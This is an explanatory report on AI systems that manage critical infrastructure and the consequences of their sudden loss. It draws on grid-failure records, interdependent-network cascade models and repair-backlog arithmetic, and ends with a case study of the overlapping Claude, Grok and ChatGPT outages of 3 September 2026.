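# AI that runs other infrastructure, and what happens when it is suddenly gone

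## What it means for AI to manage other infrastructure

Governments use the term critical infrastructure for systems such as electricity, water, telecommunications, transport, health care and finance, whose interruption would endanger people or stop much of the economy. Equipment wears out, storms bring down lines and software updates go wrong, so engineers have to keep finding faults, repairing them and altering the systems. Ordinary software has helped with that work for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of it, sometimes through a model that the utility or hospital rents from an outside supplier. If that model disappears, the cables, pumps and servers are still in place, but the system that worked out how to repair and change them is gone. No case so far shows the disappearance of AI bringing down several infrastructures at once, but smaller losses have happened,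 and the older software that did the same job has failed many times.

### The three jobs of the cognitive layer

The *cognitive layer* is the set of AI systems that diagnose, repair or redesign another infrastructure. It does not include the equipment that delivers that infrastructure's service.

Diagnosing means finding out what is wrong or soon will be. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe drones and mobile robots that inspect transmission towers and pipelines for faults. Repairing means fixing the fault. When a falling tree cuts a power line, for example, an AI system can work out which switches to open and close to reroute electricity to most of the street. Sharma and Pursiainen say a person should approve this kind of step first, because a mistake can do serious physical harm. Redesigning means changing the system itself. A phone company might use a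 model to choose sites for new masts, or a bank might use one to rewrite an old payments program in a newer language.

Redesign probably creates the deepest dependence. If a company loses a tool that only finds faults, its engineers still know the system, but if the tool had rebuilt the system, there may be nobody who ever learned how the new version works.

### Delivering a service and managing it

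A service can keep running for some time with nobody managing it. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, distinguishes the control plane, which adds, removes and changes resources, from the data plane, which does the everyday work, such as running a server or fetching a record from a database. Control planes have more moving parts and dependencies, so they are more likely to fail. Amazon's engineers therefore build data planes that keep working with their existing settings, a property they call static stability. According to AWS's *Static stability*, customers may be unable to create or change servers during a control-plane failure, but their existing servers stay available.

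Electricity grids behave in much the same way. Grid operators use an energy management system (EMS), a set of programs that displays the state of lines and power stations, operates switches remotely, adjusts generator output and simulates what would happen if another line failed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's high-voltage grid, collects reports of failures in this software. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) lists 42 failures for 2024. In 27 of them, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control their part of the grid, but none of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 earlier failures, which caused no such losses either.

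These failures don't show that a grid can do without management, because they were short, averaging 77 minutes between 2020 and 2024, and faults on any one company's lines are fairly rare. NERC's rates for the separate causes of unplanned transmission outages add up to about 0.7 an hour across its North American territory. If one control room looks after a hundredth of that territory, the chance of an outage on its lines during 77 minutes without software is a little under 1 per cent. Over a month, it should expect about five outages. This is only a rough illustration, because real faults cluster in storms and protective relays disconnect many faulty lines automatically. Still, it suggests why an unmanaged grid can look healthy for an hour or so. The grid runs until the first fault that needs a decision, and there usually isn't one in that time. The missing tool in NERC's records was also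 conventional software, and trained operators were on shift throughout.

### How one failure becomes several

A *single point of failure* is a component whose loss stops the whole service because nothing else can do its job. It can be very small. NERC describes a company that replaced a broken satellite clock, misconfigured the time signal and lost all monitoring and control.

Engineers monitor and change a system through its *management network*, the connections and tools reserved for them rather than for customers' traffic. This network can fail while the service keeps working. In some of NERC's cases, the operators worked in one control centre and their software ran in another, so a fault as ordinary as an expired licence for the encrypted link between the two could stop them from monitoring the system.

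In a *common-mode failure*, several systems fail together because they share a cause or a component. In a *cascade*, a failure in one part causes failures in others, which cause more in turn. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* gives the Texas winter storm of February 2021 as an example of a cascade. Natural gas production failed, then gas-fired power stations failed, and then the failures spread to the wider grid, the water system and the petrochemical industry.

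A common-mode failure and a cascade can look identical from the outside, because in both, several services stop at about the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, that "correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade". If a water company's leak detector and a hospital's bed-planning system both stop at nine in the morning because the AI model they share has gone down, that is a common-mode failure. It would be a cascade if the water company missed a burst main and the hospital then had to close wards for lack of water. One test is whether the hospital's system would have failed even if the water company had been working normally. The distinction matters because a second AI supplier protects against the loss of a shared model, while a water tank on the hospital roof protects against the cascade. Both kinds of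 failure can occur in the same incident.

Two systems have a *circular dependence* when each needs the other to run or restart. Telephone networks need electricity, and grid engineers need telephones to coordinate repairs. AI would add another circular dependence if the model planning a region's restart after a blackout ran in a data centre in that region.

A *fallback* is the way a service continues, by hand or with a simpler system, when the AI is unavailable. Grid companies needed fallbacks well before they used AI. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), a document from an industry forum, describes a "Spare Tire" approach to running the grid after both the main and backup control systems are lost. The number of fallbacks is a poor guide to safety because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, protections that look separate can fail together if they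 rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information. For example, if two AI suppliers run their models in the same data centre, an outage there could disable both.

### Outage, withdrawal and ordered shutdown

An AI layer can disappear in three ways. In an *outage*, it breaks and the supplier tries to fix it. In a *withdrawal*, the supplier or the customer ends access, although the model may still work. In an *ordered shutdown*, an authority has it switched off.

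An outage, a withdrawal and an ordered shutdown leave the customer in different positions. Waiting is often a sensible response to an outage. After a withdrawal, waiting achieves nothing, and the customer depends on *substitutability*, which is how quickly and fully another model or supplier can take over. Even substitution may fail in an ordered shutdown, since the order could cover every copy of a model, or models from several suppliers. But a withdrawal or a shutdown can come with notice, which an outage almost never does.

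Dependence also makes a shutdown harder to order. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical means to switch an AI system off, yet hardly be able to use them, because finance, communications or medicine would suffer and no replacement is ready. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent fallbacks, people who have kept their expertise and rehearsed transitions would all reduce the harm. Their argument is conceptual, and the size of that harm has to be measured from real cases.

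A model that keeps answering but gets worse poses a different problem. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an opinion article in the security trade press, calls this "silent drift", in which the outputs still look plausible and no alarm goes off. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until the trouble is beyond control. She wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Staff know to use the fallback when a model vanishes, but they may never get that signal if it declines slowly. Slow decline is also awkward for regulators for this reason.

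### Why the length of the absence matters

Losing an AI system for ten minutes can be disastrous for some tasks and go unnoticed in others. Automatic control tolerates the shortest interruptions. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing supply and demand on a grid within milliseconds, which people are physically too slow to do. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. An AI system in this position therefore needs another automatic device as a backup, because a person could not take over in time.

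If operators can safely leave the process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. But they still start at a disadvantage, because they take over from the failed machine without first getting a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

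After hours without the AI, undiagnosed faults accumulate and the service uses up its spare capacity. Over months, maintenance and redesign suffer too. Crews miss inspections, worn parts stay in use, and nobody can finish a partly completed software rewrite. Nothing has to break on the first day. This account is a reasonable inference more than an observation, because the best records, such as NERC's, cover losses that lasted about an hour.

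### What automation leaves for people to do

Most fallbacks ultimately depend on people, which is why Bainbridge's paper on chemical plants, power stations and aircraft still matters. She argued that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, usually the hardest ones, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

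Operators struggle both to take over from an automated system and to monitor it. Physical skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again at the controls. Knowledge of how to diagnose a fault fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and they acquire this knowledge only by trying things and seeing the results. Yet operators have to take over when something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Monitoring is also hard to sustain. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Nor can a person check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer was installed because it decides faster and takes more into account.

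She also saw that the damage could be delayed. The first people to supervise an automated plant are its former manual operators, and the plant relies on skills that their successors will never have had the chance to learn. Her remedies included a period of hands-on control in every shift and regular practice on simulators. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

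Bainbridge's argument draws on a handful of studies and considerable industry experience. It gives no rate for *skill loss*, the decline in people's ability to do a task that a machine has been doing for them, though later researchers have measured it. Even so, the argument seems to fit the cognitive layer fairly closely. Bainbridge expected diagnosis to be among the skills that fade, but she could still assume that operators would have to do it.

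### How AI is entering critical infrastructure

The broadest recent survey comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 226 sources from a search covering January 2015 to January 2026. It describes organisations adopting AI to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support operators' decisions faster than they learn how to check it. Vendors often control the models, and operators may know little about what is inside them. Staff also use chatbots that nobody approved or recorded, a practice known as shadow AI, so the company cannot easily plan for losing them.

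Thapa and colleagues sort the risks under five headings:

- the new abilities that AI gives to attackers and defenders;
- the routes by which corrupted data or models get in;
- the spread of failures from one system to another;
- the question of who really has control;
- the capacity of organisations to respond.

Shared models belong partly under spread, since one compromised model could affect many operators at once. Spread also has the thinnest evidence, with only 23 of the 226 sources dealing with it, compared with 157 on new abilities. The survey's main illustration, an AI assistant that gives grid operators bad advice after an attack, is an invented scenario. Thapa and colleagues caution that the counts measure what researchers have written about, not how often things go wrong. Their survey is about security, so a model that stops without an attack is at the edge of its scope.

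Some of the evidence on sudden loss concerns AI models that failed or were withdrawn. Much of the rest concerns older software in control rooms, telephone networks, hospitals and warehouses, where the failures were larger and better documented. The older cases are good evidence of how a service behaves when its managers can no longer see or change it. They are weaker evidence about AI that has also taken over diagnosing problems, because in most of them people still knew how to do that themselves.

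## Models of how the loss of one layer spreads

Estimates of how far damage would spread if several infrastructures lost a shared AI system rest partly on models. Most of these models describe power grids and communication networks, and a few recent ones describe AI. They give opposite results on whether connecting two systems makes them safer, largely because they differ in what happens when a component loses its support. In some models the component stops at once, while in others it keeps working but breakdowns take longer to repair.

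### Two networks that need each other

The best-known model is in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). It has two networks, for example power stations joined by power lines and control computers joined by data links. Each station depends on one computer for control, and that computer depends on the same station for electricity. Each station or computer is a node, and the links within each network are random, with an average of k links per node. A node works only if its partner works and it still has a path to the main connected group in its own network.

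When a random share of the stations is destroyed, their partner computers stop. Some of the surviving stations lose their path to the main group, so they and their partners stop too. The loss of those computers splits the data network further, which strands more computers and stops more stations. Failures pass back and forth until either the same set of nodes survives in both networks or no nodes survive.

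For random networks the outcome follows from one equation. If p is the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and P is the share still working at the end, then

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

Here e^(−kP) is the chance that a node has no link to the surviving group, so 1 − e^(−kP) is the chance that it has at least one. This term is squared because a node needs a link in both networks. For a single network, the same equation holds without the square.

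A single network keeps a main group as long as p is above 1/k, but the coupled pair needs p to be above about 2.4554/k. With four links per node, a single network therefore holds until 75% of its nodes are gone, while the pair collapses at about 39%. Solving both equations for k = 4 gives these figures:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
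| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually, but the pair still has about 31% of its nodes working at the threshold and none just beyond it. The collapse can also appear to be stopping because the losses get smaller each round. With 40% of nodes removed, the working share falls to 53%, 43%, 39% and then 36% in successive rounds before eventually reaching zero. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review partly by the same researchers, shows simulations with 128,000 nodes in which the surviving share stays nearly level for many rounds and then drops suddenly.

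In their review, the pair of networks also becomes sturdier if some nodes can manage without a partner, as a server with emergency power can. The collapse was abrupt when 80% of nodes depended on a partner and gradual when only 10% did.

### Why more connection can also help

Real grids differ from this model in two important ways. When a line fails, the power it carried shifts to every parallel path, so the next overload may occur hundreds of miles away. A substation that loses its data link usually keeps running under local controls.

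In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman, Hines and colleagues (2017) built both features into a 2,383-node simulation of the Polish grid. A control centre read power flows over the communication network and cut supply or demand to relieve overloaded lines. The researchers knocked out a random 5% of nodes, varied how much of the grid had a data link, and counted how often the grid could still serve at least half its demand.

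They ran three versions of their model. In the first, communications never failed, and more links always made the grid more robust. In the second, a communication node became more likely to fail as its area lost power, and more links still helped. In the third, a power node shut down the moment its communication node failed, and more links did harm. They considered the third version unrealistic because control networks generally have batteries. In Buldyrev's model, applied to the same grid, coupling did harm every time.

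In other models, an intermediate amount of connection is best. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), raising the measure of interconnection from 0.0005 to 0.075 cut the chance of a large cascade by 70%, because each network could take some of the other's excess load. Further connection raised the risk again. No general rule about coupling fits all these results. The effect of coupling depends on whether equipment stops when its controller disappears, which engineers can partly choose, as Amazon does with static stability.

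Korkali's result is only partly reassuring about AI. With no data links, the simulated grid behaved exactly like an uncontrolled one, so a grid that lost its control system would lose all the protection it provided. The loss could be larger still if operators had come to rely on the AI and ran their lines closer to the limit. The simulation also covered only 30 minutes and assumed the control centre always picked the best available action, whereas real operators and AI systems make mistakes.

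The historical record gives little support to the domino picture either. Danziger and Barabási (2020), in *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks*, found no convincing evidence, after a decade of such models, that cascades in the power grid set off cascades in other infrastructure. They and Korkali's group both argue that in Italy's 2003 blackout, a standard illustration of the coupled model, communication failures delayed the restoration of power but did not spread the blackout. This dependence during recovery is probably a better guide to the cognitive layer, because that layer's job includes repair.

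### One hub serving many networks

In Buldyrev's model, every station has its own computer. An AI layer looks more like a hub, because one AI model may find faults for a water company, a telephone network and several electricity utilities. The first effect of losing it is a common-mode failure, in which all these services lose a way to find and fix faults at the same time. A cascade follows only if unrepaired faults in one service start to damage another.

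Suppose, for illustration, that ten utilities each have their own diagnostic model, and each model is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If the models fail independently, at least one utility is without AI about 4.9% of the time, but all ten are almost never without it at once. If they all rent the same model, they all lose it during the same 44 hours. The average utility loses the same number of hours in both cases. However, utilities often borrow repair crews from their neighbours in an emergency, and when the shared model fails, the neighbours have lost it too.

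*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on operational resilience in finance, argues that firms building on the same few models acquire a shared dependency that no single firm can see from its own position or fix with its own controls. Choosing the same model can still be sensible for each firm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version of this idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to every decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

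Automated trading on Ethereum provides some direct evidence of what users lose when such a hub goes down. Ethereum is a public blockchain that records both the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services and compared it with this trading. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 66% two days later, and over four days the shortfall was about 15%. Programs already in operation still made price-difference trades at 99% of their usual rate during AI outages.

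This fits the distinction between delivering a service and managing it. Ethereum doesn't record who uses AI, so Wu infers the dependence from the timing. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral were also well below normal during outages, and Wu doesn't explain why. Trading programs are also very different from water pumps, which wear out. But as the hub model predicts for a short absence, work on the system slowed down while the system itself kept running.

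### When the backup fails too

A second supplier gives much less protection when some causes of failure affect both suppliers. Suppose each is down 0.5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 13 minutes. Now suppose a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from causes that affect both, such as a fault at a cloud company they both use. Those causes alone put both out of service for 0.05% of the year, or about 4.4 hours, which is twenty times as long even though neither supplier has become less reliable. Their remaining failures overlap by chance for about another 11 minutes. A third supplier exposed to the same causes would cut those 11 minutes to a few seconds but would not reduce the 4.4 hours.

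These numbers are also illustrative, and the important one, the shared tenth of downtime, is the hardest to measure. Wu counted 838 hours of disruption to Anthropic's developer services and 887 hours to OpenAI's between January 2025 and October 2026. Each total is roughly 5% of the period, ten times the rate assumed above, but it overstates complete outages because it covers several products. Among disruptions to AI developers' services with a stated cause, 27% came from an upstream cloud service. However, 95% of the status reports included no cause, and two AI companies may use different clouds. Outages at several AI companies overlapped on 3 September 2026, but one day is too little evidence to estimate how much of their downtime is shared.

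*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. This matters because infrastructure is what competing models are most likely to share. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, treats the failure of a single provider as manageable because most application developers keep a ready backup with another one. A backup protects well against one provider's own mistakes, but the calculation shows that its value falls quickly when both providers can fail from the same cause.

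Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, extend the argument to large groups of AI agents, systems that take actions as well as give answers. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but this preliminary paper gives only their own views. In their model, each agent is exposed to its own mishaps and to a common shock, such as a bad update to the AI model that all the agents use. They measure the average harm in the worst 5% of cases.

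In one of the paper's examples, a shock has a 3% chance of happening and does one unit of harm per agent, while ordinary mishaps average 0.15 units. With thousands of agents, the ordinary mishaps even out but the shock doesn't, and it accounts for three of the worst five cases in every hundred. The average harm in those five is therefore 0.15 + 3/5, or 0.75 units, compared with 0.18 across all cases. Adding more agents doesn't lower the 0.75 figure. The shocks in the paper mostly make agents do something harmful, but the arithmetic would be the same for a shock that made them disappear.

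In a model of failure that spreads from agent to agent, the outbreak stays small if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. If the average is two, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. Splitting the agents into four isolated groups limits an outbreak that begins in one place to about 20% of all agents. That limit disappears if the failure starts in all four groups, as it would in a common-mode failure such as the loss of a shared model.

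Using different models is only a partial solution. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with separate models can still have problems at the same time if they copy one another more under stress. They call their numbers illustrative, and nobody has yet fitted their model to data from real deployments.

Separately built models may also make the same mistakes, so a backup could be available and still repeat a wrong diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this possibility, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures it on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Part of that comes from the measure itself, since two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would make the same error on every question and so have perfectly correlated errors. The result is a reason to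 test whether a backup model misses the same faults as the main one, but it gives little indication of how often that happens in a control room.

### When repairs fall behind

The coupled networks and the shared-cause calculation mostly leave out time. In an example with invented numbers, an operator's equipment develops 100 faults an hour. The AI and the staff together can clear 120 an hour, and the staff alone can clear 40. When the AI goes down, the backlog grows by 60 an hour, so a six-hour outage leaves 360 faults open. When the AI returns, the operator can clear only 20 more faults an hour than develop, so clearing the backlog takes another 18 hours. If the AI and the staff together could clear 160 an hour, it would take six hours.

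So far the backlog always clears eventually. That changes if open faults cause new ones, as a leaking pipe might flood a cable duct. If each open fault causes a new one every ten hours on average, a rate of 0.1 an hour, the six-hour outage now leaves about 490 faults open. These cause 49 new faults an hour on top of the usual 100. The restored system can clear only 120 an hour, so the backlog keeps growing even though the AI is working perfectly again.

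The point of no return is

critical backlog = (repair capacity − ordinary faults per hour) ÷ new faults per open fault per hour

which here is (120 − 100) ÷ 0.1, or 200 open faults. The backlog reaches 200 just under three hours into the outage. A shorter outage is a nuisance, and a longer one doesn't end by itself. With capacity for 160 repairs an hour the critical backlog would be 600, and the operator would recover from the six-hour outage. Spare repair capacity therefore has a value that is invisible on a normal day.

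A real backlog would eventually stop growing because the amount of equipment is limited, and sensible crews would fix the most dangerous faults first. But the staff could make fewer than 40 repairs an hour if they had lost practice.

Computer engineers call it a *metastable failure* when a system stays overloaded after the original cause has ended. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Anyone who waits more than nine seconds sends the request again, up to three times. In the simulation, the load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to normal. Ten minutes later the queue was still full. Once about 100 requests were waiting, the delay exceeded nine seconds, so repeated requests kept the server overloaded. Without repeats, a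 server with any spare capacity would have cleared its queue.

Cutting the load to 8 requests a second cleared the queue quickly. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that serving original requests before repeats is a remedy that doesn't turn customers away. For a repair crew, the equivalent is to start with the faults that cause others.

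Metastable failures also happen outside simulations. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites earlier research that found 22 of them at 11 organisations and classed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade as metastable. There is less evidence that physical infrastructure can fail in the same self-sustaining way, but there is good evidence that repairs slow down when a supporting service fails.

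Danziger and Barabási collected records of more than five million US power outages in 2019. For most utilities, repairs kept pace with damage about 95% of the time, but they fell behind in the largest events. When a tropical storm flooded roads around Houston that September, more than 95% of outages over 30 kilometres from a flooded road ended within ten hours, compared with 60% of those within 5 kilometres. A general shortage of crews should have slowed repairs everywhere, so the difference suggests that the flooded roads delayed repairs.

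They describe the effect with a simple rule:

repair rate = normal rate × (1 − α(1 − y))

Here y is the share of the supporting network that still works nearby, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much repairs depend on it. If only one network depends on the other, the dependent network settles at a higher level of damage. If each needs the other for its repairs, the model has a second stable state in which everything has failed. A large enough shock can push both networks into this state, and they stay there even when repair rates are high, because each needs the other to recover first. A circular dependence between AI and the grid that powers it carries this danger. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro and La Rocca, 2015) reports a similar divide in coupled networks with repair. The system recovered fully above a critical chance of repair and collapsed abruptly below it.

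The same rule could describe an AI layer. In the invented example, losing the AI cuts repairs from 120 an hour to 40, so α is two-thirds. Nobody has published a measured value for a real utility, although a utility could estimate it roughly by working a quiet shift without its AI and counting the repairs.

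## Companies and the overlapping AI outages of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, three of the most widely used AI services had serious faults during the same few hours: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Grok, from SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. A company that kept one of them as a backup for another could have lost both at once, which is the danger described in the arithmetic on shared causes.

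### How the day went

According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, requests to Claude began to fail at about 13:23 UTC and Grok went down at 13:30. It was mid-morning in New York and mid-afternoon in western Europe, so both outages began during working hours. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, shows that the company had identified the cause of Claude's errors by 13:41. Most of the affected models had recovered by 15:25, before Anthropic deployed a fix at 16:06.

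ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had trouble more than an hour after the other two. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 14:43, and it applied a fix at about 15:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI first reported a problem on its status page at 14:58. More errors followed the fix, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows that OpenAI closed the incident at 16:55.

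| Service | Errors began (UTC) | Errors ended (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Main fault 15:17, incident closed 16:55 | Routing error |

All three services therefore had faults at once for at least 34 minutes, and perhaps an hour and a half. None went down completely. During the outage, SpaceXAI's status page listed its two American connections for software developers as down and its European one as available. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down* (2026) found that Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, still seemed to work. For some customers, the quickest fallback may have been a smaller model or a different region from the same supplier, if their software allowed this and the smaller model was good enough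 for the job.

Some reports described a fourth outage, at Google's Gemini, but the evidence for it is weak. Users complained of slow or failed answers, but CircleID found no matching entry in Google's service history, and Notebookcheck saw the Gemini models working. Schoon (2026), in *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*, noted that complaints about Gemini rose and then fell without Google declaring an outage. Gemini may have slowed as people arrived from the other services, or some users may have blamed the wrong product.

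### Who was using the Memphis data centre

SpaceXAI gave the most specific explanation, and the one that points towards a shared cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), the company apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", but did not name the partners or explain what had failed in Memphis.

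AI companies need many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run their models, and they often rent them from one another. SpaceX's listing documents, quoted in Willison (2026), describe agreements of May 2026 under which Anthropic rents computing capacity at two SpaceX data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts Anthropic's share at roughly 325,000 GPUs and describes both centres as parts of one complex in the Memphis area. Google has agreed to rent about 110,000, but Wccftech reported that its contract takes effect only in October 2026, and that Reflection, a smaller AI company, was due to start renting at Colossus II in July. So the known tenants on 3 September were Anthropic and probably Reflection, and OpenAI was not among them.

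That makes a common cause for Grok and Claude quite likely. Their problems began within seven minutes of each other. Anthropic had said in May that it would use Colossus to answer requests from Claude's paying subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). Losing those machines would therefore have affected customers immediately. Claude's users received messages that the service was overloaded, according to a machine-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). One would expect an overload if a supplier suddenly had fewer machines for the same number of requests. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, perhaps because Anthropic could move work to the capacity it rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

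But the case isn't proven. Claude's errors started slightly before Grok's, which counts against the Memphis failure having caused both, although 13:30 looks like a rounded time. Anthropic called its problem an infrastructure issue without saying whose infrastructure, and WIRED reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an external source. Anthropic could settle the matter by saying whether it lost machines in Memphis.

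There is much less reason to think that ChatGPT's outage had the same cause. OpenAI named a different fault, which began 80 minutes after Claude's, though its status entry for the incident gives no cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no failures in their cloud services that day, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, and the network company Cloudflare told the magazine that its services were running normally. The most likely explanation is that two services failed from a shared cause, and that the fault at the third was either a coincidence or an indirect effect of the first two failures.

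### When users move to the next service

ITPro reports a theory, popular on social media at the time, that people locked out of Claude and Grok turned to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If the theory is right, the Claude and Grok outages indirectly caused ChatGPT's, which would make this a small cascade.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily displaced customers could overload the remaining suppliers. Three suppliers each receive 100 requests a second and can handle 130. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, those two have room for 60 extra requests a second, so up to 60% of the displaced customers can move. If two fail, there are 200 displaced requests a second and room for only 30, so the last supplier is overloaded if more than 15% of the displaced customers move. If all of them move, it receives 300 requests a second and can answer at most 43% of them,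 so many of its regular customers are turned away too.

Software can switch to another service at the first error, while people take longer because they have to notice the fault, open the other service and perhaps create an account. As more companies build in an automatic backup, as analysts advise, the surge after an outage becomes larger and more sudden. Repeated requests add to the load, as they did in the simulated server.

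Whether this happened to OpenAI is uncertain. The timing allows it, because Claude and Grok had been failing for over an hour before ChatGPT did. Engadget also notes that complaints about ChatGPT began at around 14:30, shortly before the time OpenAI gave for its routing error. But a routing error sends traffic to the wrong place, and can happen without a surge in users. Earlier outages provide little evidence either. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reported that Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot became busier during a ChatGPT outage in June 2026, but gave no figures. OpenAI's traffic data from 13:30 to 14:43 would be good evidence, since a surge should appear before the errors.

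### What businesses lost

Nobody has published a count of the business losses on 3 September. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that downtime can cause lost revenue, delayed decisions and breaches of contract, but he was describing outages in general. The news coverage is about people who could not use chatbots or programming tools for a few hours. It includes no reports of failures in electricity, water, telephones or hospitals.

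One reason is probably that the outage was short. Another is that much of the work companies give to these services, such as writing code or summarising documents, can wait until the afternoon. The best measurement of what an AI outage does to work is still Wu's study of Ethereum, where new work slowed and existing programs kept trading. A similar pattern among ordinary companies on 3 September would have looked like a slow morning and would not have made the news.

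Chatbot users notice a failure immediately, but a failure can go unnoticed when AI works on a schedule with nobody watching. On 13 November 2026, Claude had several hours of trouble with logins, errors and links to other software. Anthropic (2026) reported that day that scheduled tasks could run more than two hours late, that some runs had not happened at all, and that scans by its security product were delayed. If an overnight check of a company's systems doesn't run, staff may simply see no warnings, which is also what they see when everything is fine. A utility that uses AI to inspect equipment on a schedule therefore needs an alarm for missed inspections that runs independently of the AI service.

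### Why AI services fail

The outages that AI companies have explained mostly began in the software and networks around the models. OpenAI (2026) traced half an hour of errors on 4 March to an internal scheduling system that carried out a large batch of queued changes at once, which reduced the capacity for running models. On 2 June a configuration change used up capacity that several OpenAI products shared, and OpenAI wrongly rejected requests to Codex with the error code normally used for customers who send too many. In another outage, OpenAI changed how it routed traffic, and an internal service was still running a version that could not work with the new routes. That service could no longer fetch users' data, so people could not log in, although nothing was wrong with the models.

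These are failures in the control plane, an AI service's own management layer. A company that hands its repairs to an AI model also depends on the systems that schedule, configure and route requests to that model, which few of the company's engineers will ever see.

Outages can also start with suppliers, in equipment the AI company doesn't own. On 23 July 2026 an infrastructure provider's network maintenance went wrong and disrupted traffic to one of OpenAI's regions. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but then the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of traffic intended to knock a site offline, caused a second wave of disruption. The defences may have misidentified returning customers as an attack. OpenAI put the total disruption at nearly seven hours.

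AI services also depend on the software they are supposed to operate. For a little over 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, Claude could not reliably read or search customers' email and calendars through its link to Microsoft 365, because Microsoft's service had failed. The model could still answer questions. A control room could have the same problem if its AI model were working but the link to the sensors had gone down. For the operators, the AI would in effect be gone, although the supplier's status page might show nothing wrong with the model.

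Some failures, such as silent drift, never appear as an outage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a real case, in which three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

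### How often the services are available

Anthropic publishes the share of the previous 90 days that each of its services was available. The table compares the figures shown on 10 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) with those shown on 26 August (Anthropic, 2026). Other companies' software uses Claude through the API, so the API figures are the most relevant to a utility or a bank.

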